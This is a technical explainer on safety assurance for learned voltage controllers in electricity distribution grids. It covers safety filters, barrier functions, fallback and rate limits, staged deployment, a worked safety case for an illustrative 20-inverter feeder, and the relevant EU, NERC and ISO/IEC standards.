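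With one inverter, a voltage of 1.04 pu and x = 0.2, a proposed increase of 0.10 pu in reactive power would raise the voltage to 1.06. The filter cuts the increase to 0.05, which should bring the voltage to the 1.05 limit. But if x is really 0.3, the voltage reaches 1.055. At the next reading, the filter would reduce reactive power enough to bring the voltage back within the limit. The violation therefore lasts one update, which is harmless for an inverter that updates every second but more serious for one that updates every five minutes.

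To prevent the violation, the filter has to use the largest plausible x and leave room for other errors:

increase in reactive power ≤ (1.05 − v − m) / x_max

With x_max = 0.3 and no other errors, the largest increase is 0.033 pu. If the sensor can be wrong by 0.003 pu and customers can raise the voltage by 0.004 pu before the next reading, the margin m is 0.007 pu and the largest increase falls to 0.01 pu. When the voltage is above 1.043 pu, the filter has to lower it, even if it is still within limits. To do so, the filter should assume the smallest plausible x, because a weak response would leave the voltage too high.

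Planning for the worst case can severely restrict a controller's actions. In *Distributionally Robust Safety Filter for Learning-Based Control in Active Distribution Systems*, Nguyen and Choi (2023) instead require the limits to hold with a chosen probability, even though the exact distribution of model errors is unknown. For example, if x is normally distributed with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.02, allowing for x up to 0.233 covers 95% of cases. Covering 95% under any distribution with the same mean and standard deviation requires allowing for x up to 0.287. Starting from 1.04 pu, the largest allowed increase then falls from 0.043 to 0.035 pu. In simulations on 33-bus and 123-bus feeders, Nguyen and Choi's filter greatly reduced violations during training and kept the actions close to the best ones.

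A filter can protect a battery's reserve in the same way. If the battery can deliver 60 MWh and 50 MWh is committed as reserve, the filter would limit discharge over the next 15 minutes to 40 MW, which would use the spare 10 MWh. With a 20 MWh margin for errors in the state of charge, the filter would block discharge. It must also lift its limit when the grid operator calls on the reserve, or the battery couldn't deliver it.

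### When no action is safe

Sometimes the optimisation has no solution. If the voltage is 1.06 pu and the inverter can absorb only another 0.02 pu, it can lower the voltage only to 1.056 pu at x = 0.2. On a larger feeder, lowering a high voltage at one bus may push another below its limit. If the program only returns an error in these cases, the inverter gets no instruction while a voltage is outside its limits.

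The usual remedy is to allow violations but penalise them, so the filter minimises the squared distance from the proposal plus M times the violation. M has to be large, or the result can violate the limit even when a safe action is available. In the example that starts at 1.04 pu, this happens with M = 0.3, which gives an increase of 0.07 pu and a voltage of 1.054 pu. Any M above 0.5 gives the correct increase of 0.05 pu.

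*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) lists missing solutions and deadlock as open problems. In a deadlock, the policy keeps proposing an action that the filter blocks, and the system gets stuck in a safe but useless state. For example, if a battery's policy proposes discharging at every step and the filter blocks it each time, the battery could sit idle for hours even if charging would have been profitable.

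### Barrier functions

A barrier function h measures the distance to danger. It is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For the upper voltage limit, h can simply be 1.05 − v. The controller then has to satisfy

h(k+1) ≥ (1 − α) h(k)

at every step, where α is between 0 and 1. If h starts positive, it can never become negative, so the voltage can approach the limit but not cross it. In continuous time, the condition becomes dh/dt ≥ −αh, where α can be any positive rate.

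With α = 1, this is the ordinary filter. With α = 0.3 and a voltage of 1.04, h may fall from 0.010 to 0.007, so the filter allows an increase of only 0.015 pu at x = 0.2. If x is really 0.3, the voltage reaches 1.0445 and stays within the limit. In this example, the voltage would cross the limit only if x were more than three times the assumed value. The disadvantage is that the inverter needs several steps to use the last part of its permitted range, even when it could safely do so at once.

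Finding a barrier function is harder when a system can be within its limits now but unable to avoid violating them later, like the four-bus grid before its collapse. For that grid, the function has to include the generator's reactive limit and the tap changer as well as the voltage. The monotone policies with Lyapunov guarantees make the voltage settle but don't keep it within limits on the way. Kushwaha and Biron find that combining barrier and Lyapunov guarantees has become the most active part of the field since 2022. They see large numbers of variables and incomplete measurements as the main obstacles to using either kind, and a distribution feeder usually has both problems.

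### Falling back to a simple controller

A safeguard can hand control to a simpler controller that engineers have verified, instead of correcting the policy's actions one by one. Damare and colleagues built such a system for a simulated microgrid with solar panels, a battery and a diesel generator. A neural network normally controlled the solar inverter's voltage, with a conventional droop controller as the fallback. The voltage had to stay within 3% of its target.

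A barrier function, calculated in advance for the droop controller, identifies states from which that controller can keep the voltage safe. Every 3.2 milliseconds, a decision module predicts the function's value one step ahead under the learned controller's proposed action and subtracts a bound on the prediction error. The module switches to the droop controller if the result isn't positive or if any variable could leave its permitted range within the step.

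To test the switch, the team used a deliberately bad controller that kept raising the voltage towards the limit of 0.4944 kV. Over 100 runs, the module switched at an average of 0.4921 kV, about three steps before a violation. Switching this late lets the learned controller keep control for as long as possible, but three steps is only about 10 milliseconds, so a measurement delay of that length could use up the whole margin.

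The network reached the target voltage in 68 to 81 milliseconds on average, compared with 102 to 116 for the droop controller, and the module never had to switch in those runs. When the team moved the network to a different microgrid layout without retraining, the voltage still settled, but in one case its average deviation was 4.7 times as large. A fallback should limit this kind of decline. The proof applies to a simplified model of the microgrid, whose voltages differed from those of the detailed simulator by at most 0.21%, and a real microgrid would probably differ more.

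### How the switch can cause a disturbance

A fallback controller that starts from the wrong setting can push the voltage out of range even if both controllers work correctly. Suppose an inverter with x = 0.2 is absorbing 0.30 pu of reactive power to lower the voltage from 1.06 to 1.00 pu. The fallback, a droop rule with a gain of 4, sets reactive power to zero at 1.00 pu, so the inverter stops absorbing and the voltage jumps back to 1.06 pu.

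| Steps after the switch | Voltage if droop takes over at once (pu) | Voltage if the inverter moves a quarter of the way each step (pu) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 1.060 | 1.015 |
| 2 | 1.012 | 1.023 |
| 3 | 1.050 | 1.028 |
| 4 | 1.020 | 1.030 |

Both versions end at 1.033 pu, but only the gradual one stays within the limits throughout. The fallback should therefore start from the inverter's present output. It can't move too slowly, though, because the switch may have happened in an emergency.

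Many inverters may also switch at the same time, for example when a central data link fails. If each one briefly stops absorbing reactive power, the combined voltage rise could trip relays that one inverter alone would not trip.

Repeated switching is another risk. If the policy regains control as soon as the voltage looks safe, it may cause the same problem again and lose control a moment later. Damare and colleagues return control to the policy only when the barrier value, given how fast it is changing, is large enough to make another switch unlikely for several steps.

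The right fallback also depends on the state of the grid. Setting a faulty inverter's output to zero is usually acceptable on a feeder connected to the main grid, but it would black out an island where that inverter is the only grid-forming one.

### Rate limits and independent protection

A rate limit restricts how far the output can move in one step, and it can be set with very little knowledge of the grid. If reactive power can change by at most 0.02 pu per step and x is at most 0.3, the controller can move the voltage by at most 0.006 pu per step. A faulty policy would need at least nine steps to push the voltage from 1.00 pu past the upper limit.

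The limit also keeps voltage swings small when the control loop is unstable. With x = 0.2 and the 0.02 pu limit, the voltage error of the inverter with a gain of 11 falls from 0.050 to 0.002 pu in 12 steps and then alternates between +0.002 and −0.002. The loop is still unstable, but the swings are too small to matter much, apart from the wear they cause. However, the limit also slows the response in an emergency. An overvoltage cascade may require a large change in reactive power within a tenth of a second, so some designs will need to let the inverter increase its absorption of reactive power faster when the voltage is very high.

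Protection relays are the last safeguard. They should have their own sensors, and an update to the learned policy shouldn't be able to change their settings. The limits must be ordered so that the filter acts first, then the fallback, and the relay only if both fail, because a trip can itself start an overvoltage cascade.

Using several safeguards helps much less if they share a weakness. If a filter and a fallback each fail in one dangerous case in 100, and the failures are independent, both fail in one case in 10,000. If half of each one's failures come from the same faulty sensor, both fail in about one case in 200.

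### Releasing a controller in stages

Hardware tests can expose delays and faults that a simulator leaves out, but they can't reproduce every condition on a real feeder. A utility can reduce the remaining risk by giving the controller authority gradually.

| Stage | Where the policy's output goes | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Only to a log | Crashes, poor handling of bad data, proposals that the filter would reject | Instability in the feedback loop |
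| Advice | To an operator, who decides | Proposals that conflict with operators' knowledge | Fast failures, and errors that operators approve out of habit |
| Limited closed loop | To a few devices, within a narrow range | Oscillation and delays at those sites | Interactions between many devices |
| Wider use | To many devices | Interactions, as numbers grow | Rare weather and faults |

Shadow running misses instability because the old controller still controls the voltage. When the voltage is 0.01 pu too high, the logged output for the inverter with a gain of 11 would be to absorb another 0.11 pu. The direction is right, and the amount may not look alarming in a log. The growing swings appear only once the inverter's own actions affect the next voltage reading.

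A trial without failures is also weak evidence that a controller is safe. Thirty days without a failure are consistent with a failure on up to about 10% of days, and a trial in spring doesn't test the controller in a summer heatwave. Engineers should recalculate the combined gain before adding more devices, because a system that is stable with two inverters can be unstable with ten. Frequent interventions by the filter are another reason to wait, because they show that the policy is relying on it.

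Statistical methods can help decide when a policy is ready for the next stage. *Conformal Policy Control*, by Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), uses data from a policy known to be safe to calculate how far a new one may depart from it at a chosen level of risk. In a limited closed loop, the new controller could start close to the old one and be allowed to depart further as evidence accumulated. The experiments covered tasks such as question answering and biomolecular engineering, so the method is untested on a grid.

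*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) presents a way to certify a new policy before it takes any real action, using only records from the safe policy already in operation. The method gives more weight to recorded actions that the new policy would take more often than the current one. If the current policy absorbs 0.05 pu in 20% of similar situations and the new one would do so in 80%, each of those records counts four times. The guarantee holds even if the simulator is poor, though more real data may then be needed. It also covers an unlimited series of updates, which would suit a controller like the one in Jiangsu that engineers retrained twice a week.

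The weighting works only if the existing controller sometimes takes the actions the new one would take. A conventional droop rule always gives the same output for the same voltage, so its records contain no evidence about any other response. Before it could certify a replacement, the utility would have to add small random variations to the existing controller's output, within limits it already knows to be safe, and collect data.

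## Building the safety case for a learned grid controller

After fitting a learned controller with a filter, a fallback and independent relays, a utility still has to decide whether the whole system is safe enough to switch on. In many high-risk industries, the operator supports that decision with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Because the argument depends on the setting, a good case for a controller on one feeder wouldn't justify installing the same controller on another.

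Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale fire of 1957 (Habli, Hawkins et al., 2025, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*). Offshore oil and the railways followed after major accidents in the late 1980s. Under a safety case, the regulator sets a goal and the company has to argue that its design meets it. This suits technologies that change faster than anyone can write detailed rules.

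### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the inverters return to a safe setting if the data link fails". The evidence is test results, calculations and records, and the argument explains why they support the claim. Engineers break a large claim into subclaims until each is small enough for evidence to support directly. Many draw the result as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols they also use to record the assumptions behind each claim.

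A defeater is a reason a claim might be false or its evidence might not support it. Suppose a utility claims, based on a test, that all its inverters switch to the fallback within two seconds. If three of them later fail to switch in service, the claim is false. If the manufacturer has changed the firmware since the test, the claim may still be true, but the test no longer supports it. The team can respond to a defeater by changing the design, collecting more evidence or narrowing the claim. If it can do none of these, it should record the doubt for whoever approves the system.

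### An illustrative case: 20 inverters on one feeder

The following case is an illustration. The feeder doesn't exist, and its numbers are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

Twenty solar inverters share a feeder, and each can supply or absorb up to 0.03 pu of reactive power. Every five minutes, a computer in the substation reads the voltage at each inverter. A small neural network for each inverter then calculates how far to change that inverter's reactive power to bring the voltage closer to 1.00 pu. The utility trained the 20 networks together in simulation with reinforcement learning and stopped all learning before installation. A rate limit outside the networks restricts each change to 0.005 pu, and a safety filter checks every command.

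The inverters' combined effect on voltage depends on how the feeder's switches are set. If every inverter raises its reactive power by 0.001 pu, the most sensitive voltage rises by 0.002 pu in the normal arrangement and by 0.003 pu when a neighbouring substation supplies the feeder, so the combined sensitivity is 2.0 in the first case and 3.0 in the second.

The controller may operate only under these conditions:

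- The main grid supplies the feeder through one of these two switching arrangements.
- At least 19 of the 20 voltage readings are less than 30 seconds old.
- All the inverters run the firmware that the utility tested.
- Nobody has added an inverter or capacitor bank since the last stability calculation.

The team identifies four hazards. Customers' voltage could stay outside its limits long enough to damage equipment, the controller could cause voltage swings that don't die away, all 20 inverters could disconnect at once, or an undetected island could leave a line live while a crew repairs it.

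The top claim is that the controller will cause one of these events less than once in 20 years under the stated conditions. Its subclaims concern stability, data, fallback, protection and monitoring.

### Why testing is not enough

Suppose the team runs 10,000 simulated scenarios, drawn independently from the conditions that the feeder will actually meet, and the networks never give a dangerous command. If the true probability of a dangerous command is p, the chance of this result is

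(1 − p)^10,000

This chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003, so the team can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 3 in 10,000. A controller that makes a decision every five minutes makes 105,120 a year, so the test result is still compatible with up to about 31 dangerous commands a year. The true number may be far lower, but this test can't show that.

When a large number of tests produce no failures, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. The table shows how many tests stricter targets would need.

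| Target | Average time between dangerous commands | Tests needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| One a year | 1 year | about 315,000 |
| One in a million decisions | 9.5 years | 3 million |
| One in a billion decisions | 9,500 years | 3 billion |

A fast simulator could run three million scenarios, but making them representative is harder. Suppose the controller always fails in a switching arrangement that occurs for one hour a year, or 12 of its 105,120 annual decisions. A random sample of 10,000 scenarios would have a 32% chance of missing that arrangement. If the simulator leaves it out entirely, running more scenarios will not reveal the problem.

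If the controller fails a test and the team corrects the networks, the team needs 10,000 new scenarios for the next test. A perfect score on the original 10,000 would be weak evidence, because the correction was made to fit them.

### Trusting the safeguards instead of the network

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain that engineers of conventional high-risk systems rely on a nearly complete understanding of how the system works to reach levels of confidence that testing can't provide. Bloomfield and Rushby think such an understanding is currently infeasible for a neural network, because its developers arrive at its inner workings by experiment. They recommend trusting the network as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler safeguards, at least some of them conventionally engineered. They contrast this with trying to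 make the AI itself trustworthy through training, testing and restrictions, and they regard most real designs as a mixture of the two.

Safeguards also greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. If the team sends 3,000 deliberately dangerous commands to the filter and the filter stops all of them, the team can be 95% confident that it misses no more than about one in 1,000. With the limit of 31 dangerous commands a year, that miss rate would mean about 0.03 serious events a year, or one in 32 years, which meets the target. To show the same thing by testing the networks alone, the team would need about 10 million scenarios without a failure.

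This calculation assumes that the filter's misses are unrelated to the cause of the bad command. If 1% of dangerous commands come from a fault that also makes the filter miss them, such as a wrong voltage reading that both the controller and the filter use, the rate rises to about one serious event every three years. Most of the work in the safety case therefore goes into finding such shared causes.

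Using a separate safeguard to check a learned controller suits voltage control better than driving. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a safeguard for a self-driving car often needs AI to recognise other vehicles, so it can share the weaknesses of the system it checks. A voltage filter needs only a voltmeter, a network model and some arithmetic.

Their view of neural networks is probably too pessimistic for this example. Each network has a single input, so a program can check its slope at every voltage, and the safety case can rely on the networks to some extent because of that. But the check doesn't establish how the feeder will behave when the networks are controlling it. Bloomfield and Rushby also warn that many failures in complex systems come from unexpected interactions between parts that each work correctly.

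### AMLAS and its six stages

The University of York has developed several methods for building safety cases for AI. The most detailed is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*. AMLAS starts from the safety requirements for the whole system and provides a template argument for each stage of development. The right-hand column of the table applies it to the illustrative feeder.

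| Stage | What the team has to show | On the feeder |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | What the learned component does, where it operates and which hazards it can affect | Operating conditions and four hazards |
| 2. Requirements | That the requirements for the model match those for the system | "Voltage must settle" becomes a limit on each network's slope |
| 3. Data | That the data for training and testing suit those requirements | Simulated days covering both switching arrangements and all seasons |
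| 4. Learning | That the choice of model and training method suits them too | A network design that keeps the slope within its limit |
| 5. Verification | That the model meets the requirements on inputs it didn't train on | Slope check and 10,000 new scenarios |
| 6. Deployment | That the requirements still hold in the real system | Hardware tests, then a limited closed loop |

The team may have to go back to an earlier stage. For example, if verification shows that the controller fails during heatwaves, the team may have to change the requirements and collect more data.

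AMLAS mainly covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples and doesn't change after training. Its worked example is a road-sign detector. Reinforcement learning doesn't have a fixed, labelled dataset, because the policy's actions determine which situations occur in training. For the feeder controller, the data stage therefore has to cover the simulator as well as the recorded weather and demand.

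### York's arguments for reinforcement learning and whole systems

An earlier York proposal, *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018), considers a reinforcement learning system that keeps learning while it operates. Its safety argument has four subclaims: the system's present configuration is safe, it can change its configuration safely, it can move safely to a fail-safe state when it can't change safely, and that state is itself safe.

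The networks on the illustrative feeder don't learn in service, so their configuration changes only when the utility installs an update. For a controller like the one in Jiangsu, which engineers retrained twice a week, the second subclaim would need new evidence roughly 100 times a year.

Bragg and Habli leave the evidence for future work and list seven open challenges, including how to choose rewards and when a system should fail safe. They also warn that too many constraints can make a system less safe. The feeder's rate limit may be an example, because it also slows the response to a sudden overvoltage.

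The BIG argument (balanced, integrated and grounded) covers the whole system in four parts. One addresses safety alongside other ethical concerns, and another addresses the wider system, including its safeguards and human oversight. A third, based on AMLAS, covers models built for a particular purpose. The fourth covers general-purpose models, so it would apply to the feeder only if the utility added something like Yang and colleagues' language-model scheduler.

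The ethical part is relevant to voltage control because the controller can treat customers unequally. Inverters far from the substation have the most effect on voltage, so they tend to absorb or supply the most reactive power. An inverter rated at 10 kVA that absorbs 4.4 kVAr can deliver at most √(10² − 4.4²), or about 9.0 kW, of active power. Its owner could lose up to 10% of the inverter's output on a sunny afternoon, while a neighbour near the substation loses nothing.

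It is unclear whether anyone has published a safety case for a learned grid controller. The examples for York's methods come mostly from other fields. Paterson and colleagues report uses of AMLAS in healthcare, cars and aerospace, and the examples that Habli and colleagues discuss include a reinforcement learning system that recommends treatment for sepsis.

### Evidence on stability and data

The stability subclaim is that voltage errors die away in both switching arrangements. In the linear feeder model, this happens if the steepest slope of any network, multiplied by the combined sensitivity, is below 2. The design limits the slope to 0.5, so the product is 1.0 in the normal arrangement and 1.5 when the neighbouring substation supplies the feeder. The evidence is a slope check on all 20 networks, the sensitivity calculation and a hardware test with realistic delays. If readings arrived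 one update late, the limit on the product would fall to 1 and the second arrangement would be unstable.

The strongest defeater is a switching arrangement that nobody analysed. During a storm, an operator might supply the feeder by a longer route with a combined sensitivity of 4.5. The product would then be 2.25, and the voltage could start to swing. The rate limit would stop the swings from growing beyond about 0.011 pu either side of the target. The stability subclaim would be false, but a serious event would be unlikely unless the voltage was already close to a limit.

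For the data subclaim, the team has to show that the simulator and the live readings represent the real feeder. When the neighbouring substation supplies the feeder, the loop becomes unstable if the true sensitivity is a third higher than the estimate of 3.0. To check the estimate, the utility could repeatedly raise the reactive power of all 20 inverters by 0.002 pu and see whether the most sensitive voltage rises by about 0.006 pu on average over many trials. It should also compare the simulator's voltages with meter readings from days not used to build it.

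The most serious doubt about the data is that the records may not include a day like the worst one the controller will face. A simulator that matches a mild year to within 0.003 pu might still be wrong in a heatwave, when air conditioners make up much of the load. More tests on the same records wouldn't resolve this. The team could instead narrow the top claim by adding the condition that the inverters return to their conventional droop settings whenever demand exceeds the highest level on record.

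### Evidence on fallback and protection

If the controller or its data link fails, each inverter should switch to a droop rule without causing a harmful jump in voltage. Suppose 20 inverters are each absorbing 0.02 pu at noon, which keeps the most sensitive voltage at 1.03 pu. If the link fails and they all reset to zero, that voltage rises by 0.02 × 2.0, or 0.04 pu, to 1.07 pu. Resetting one inverter would typically raise it by only about 0.002 pu, which could go unnoticed. The main evidence must therefore be a test in which all 20 inverters lose the link together and start the droop rule from their present settings.

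A firmware update is the strongest defeater here because it can change what an inverter does when the link fails. If the manufacturer updates all 20 inverters overnight, the test result no longer applies.

The protection subclaim is that relays and islanding detection work whatever the controller does. Evidence includes wiring records showing the relays have their own sensors, proof that the controller's account can't change relay settings, and trip tests during the most extreme commands the rate limit allows.

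None of this evidence would show that the controller can prevent an island from being detected. Suppose the feeder separates from a 60 Hz grid while its loads absorb 0.30 pu of reactive power and its capacitors supply 0.20 pu. If the inverters supplied none, frequency would move towards 60 × √(0.30/0.20), or about 73 Hz, and they would trip at once. But if the controller had told the inverters to supply 0.10 pu to support a low voltage, reactive supply and demand would balance at 60 Hz. If active power also balanced, passive detection could miss the island, even though the controller, relays and capacitors were all working correctly. To answer this defeater, the utility would need either evidence that active detection still works at those settings or a direct trip signal from the substation.

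### Monitoring and when permission ends

The monitoring subclaim is that the utility will notice a broken assumption before it causes harm. At a combined sensitivity of 3.0, the rate limit lets the controller move the voltage by up to 0.015 pu per update. A faulty controller would need four updates to push the voltage from 1.00 pu past 1.05 pu, and the fourth comes 15 minutes after the first, so the monitor has 15 minutes to respond. From 1.04 pu, a single bad update would be enough, so the filter would have to stop the command.

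Engineers can test the monitor by introducing faults, such as a frozen reading, swapped sensor labels or a wrong switch position, without telling the people who run it, and then recording how long detection takes. The strongest reason to doubt the monitor is that it may use the same readings as the controller. A few independent meters at the most sensitive points would help, but they wouldn't cover every customer.

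The utility should decide in advance when it will withdraw the controller's permission to operate. Otherwise, managers who have paid for the project will have to decide after something has gone wrong.

| What happens | Immediate response | Needed before restarting |
|---|---|---|
| The switches move to an arrangement outside the approved two | Inverters change to droop | Return to an approved arrangement, or a new stability calculation |
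| Two or more readings are late, or an independent meter differs by over 0.01 pu | Inverters change to droop | Repaired sensors or links, and a check of recent commands |
| Voltage alternates above and below its target for six updates | Inverters change to droop | An explanation and a new stability check |
| The filter changes more than 1% of commands in a week | The controller runs in shadow mode | A review of the networks and the simulator |
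| A fallback, relay or monitoring test fails | Closed-loop use ends | Repair and a complete repeat of the test |
| New networks, new firmware or a new inverter | Permission lapses | New evidence for every subclaim affected |

The thresholds are also assumptions, and the team would have to justify them. If they are too strict, the inverters will keep changing between the two modes, and each change can disturb the voltage.

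### Binding rules

The EU AI Act lists AI systems that serve as safety components in electricity supply as high-risk, according to Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure*. The requirements for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus amendments, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). For AI in products that already fall under EU safety legislation, the new date is 2 August 2028.

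Whether an AI system in the electricity sector is high-risk depends largely on whether it counts as a safety component. Cobalt, a law firm, notes that the amendments clarify the definition. A learned system that decides when to trip a line would probably count. The illustrative controller is a less clear case, because it regulates voltage while separate relays protect people and equipment. A utility would need legal advice on the amended wording. The Act doesn't require a safety case, but much of the same evidence would be useful for meeting its requirements for high-risk systems, which include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight.

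In North America, NERC's reliability standards are mandatory for the bulk power system, which is mainly the transmission grid and large power plants. They generally don't cover local distribution, so they probably wouldn't apply to the illustrative controller. A controller that set voltages on the transmission grid, as in Jiangsu, would have to comply with them. But Stewart and colleagues, at Idaho National Laboratory (INL), say that existing grid standards, including NERC's cybersecurity rules, don't fully address risks specific to AI. They also find no standard way to test whether AI is safe to deploy on a grid. New York's order to its utilities is also binding, but it doesn't require proof that a controller is safe.

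### Voluntary standards

IEC 61508 is the main international standard for functional safety, meaning the safety functions that electronic and programmable systems perform. It isn't law, but regulators may expect companies to follow it, and contracts may call for it. For a safety function that operates continuously, even the lowest of its four levels requires a rate below one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. The 10,000 scenarios in the illustration are too few to demonstrate that rate, by a factor of about 360. This is a good reason to give the safety function to a conventional filter and relays rather than to the neural networks.

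Complying with the standard is also difficult because of how developers build AI. The Institution of Engineering and Technology's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) concludes that AI methods differ greatly from those that conventional safety standards recommend, and that developers will have to make other safety arguments where the standards don't fit. It adds that following its own advice may not be enough to comply with the law.

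International standards bodies are working on the same gap. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) is a technical report, so it offers guidance instead of requirements. It covers AI used inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around equipment that AI controls, and AI used to design safety functions. The illustrative feeder is an example of the second.

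A planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, would contain requirements to use alongside existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* will give examples of how to use the specification, but it was still a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026.

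### Government and industry advice

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, voluntary guidance for operators of critical infrastructure. The guidance calls for much of the evidence in the illustrative case. It advises operators to test AI away from live equipment first, including with hardware in the loop, and to set thresholds at which control returns to a system without AI. It also advises them to log the AI's inputs and outputs under a separate identity, which would help investigators tell its commands from those of a person or another program.

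Under the guidance, operators should also check whether an established technology would meet their needs before choosing AI. For the feeder, that means comparing the neural networks with well-tuned droop settings. If the networks reduce voltage violations only slightly, the benefit may not justify the added risk or the cost of the safety case.

CISA and its partners recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. On the feeder, a person approving every command would have to review 288 sets a day. The guidance also suggests using safety thresholds and independent sensors to decide when a person should step in, which is more realistic. It is firmer about language models, which it says "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for such equipment.

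To help utilities decide how much evidence to demand, Stewart and colleagues rank AI uses by how serious the consequences could be if someone manipulated the data or the model. They consider factors such as outage size, injuries, equipment damage and cost. In their main example, the consequences are lowest for predictive maintenance, moderate for checking models and data, moderate to high for locating faults, and highest for autonomous grid control. They recommend the strictest testing and monitoring for the highest category.

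Stewart and colleagues also rank the consequences of not using AI. They rate the consequences as high for fault detection, because outages could last longer, and moderate for autonomous grid control. Together, the two rankings suggest that utilities should adopt AI for finding faults sooner than for controlling the grid. The rankings are expert judgements, and Stewart and colleagues warn that the actual severity depends on the system and its setting.

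One of their examples sets too low a standard for a controller that acts often. They suggest that a utility might allow closed-loop operation after the AI's recommendations were correct 99% of the time in a pilot. At one decision every five minutes, that would allow about 1,050 wrong decisions a year. Many might be harmless, but the percentage doesn't measure how many are dangerous.

Idaho National Laboratory (INL) has since published its *Cognito Workbook 2026*, which helps utilities assess whether they are ready for AI and also starts from consequences. Another 2026 proposal, the Adaptive AI Governance Framework for the Electric Sector (AAIGF-E), links its recommendations to NERC's cybersecurity standards and the US government's voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The Center for International AI Governance and Innovation, founded by the AAIGF-E's co-developer, says the framework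 is available on SSRN, a paper-sharing site for researchers. The links to existing standards could save a utility some duplicate paperwork, but the AAIGF-E has no legal force, and following it wouldn't show that a particular feeder is stable.

### Do safety cases make systems safer?

Critics object that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports existing beliefs. A team that has to argue its controller is safe may collect passed tests and stop looking for failures. Readers of the finished document may not notice the bias, because 10,000 successful scenarios look impressive even if nobody tested the switching arrangement that makes the controller fail.

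Safety cases can also become mere paperwork. Habli and colleagues, who support their use, acknowledge this risk and cite the review that followed the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. They also report the criticism that no robust evidence shows safety cases work as a way of regulating. Organisations adopt them because the approach seems sensible.

One reply is that defeaters make the search for failures part of the method. An independent team with its own budget and the authority to delay the launch could look for defeaters. On the illustrative feeder, 10,000 random scenarios could easily miss a switching arrangement that occurs for one hour a year, but an engineer who listed every possible arrangement would find it in an afternoon. This works only if the team is independent. If the controller's supplier pays the reviewers and chooses what they see, they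 may list only defeaters that the supplier can answer.

Supporters also point out that the alternatives have weaknesses. A company can follow a checklist without asking whether it covers the real hazards, and a checklist written for conventional software would probably omit the slope of a neural network. Habli and colleagues argue that the greatest strength of safety cases is the mindset of continually questioning a system's safety throughout its life. That is plausible but hard to measure. A utility could at least compare its safety case's predictions with what happens in service, such as how often the filter intervenes and how long the monitor takes to detect a planted fault.
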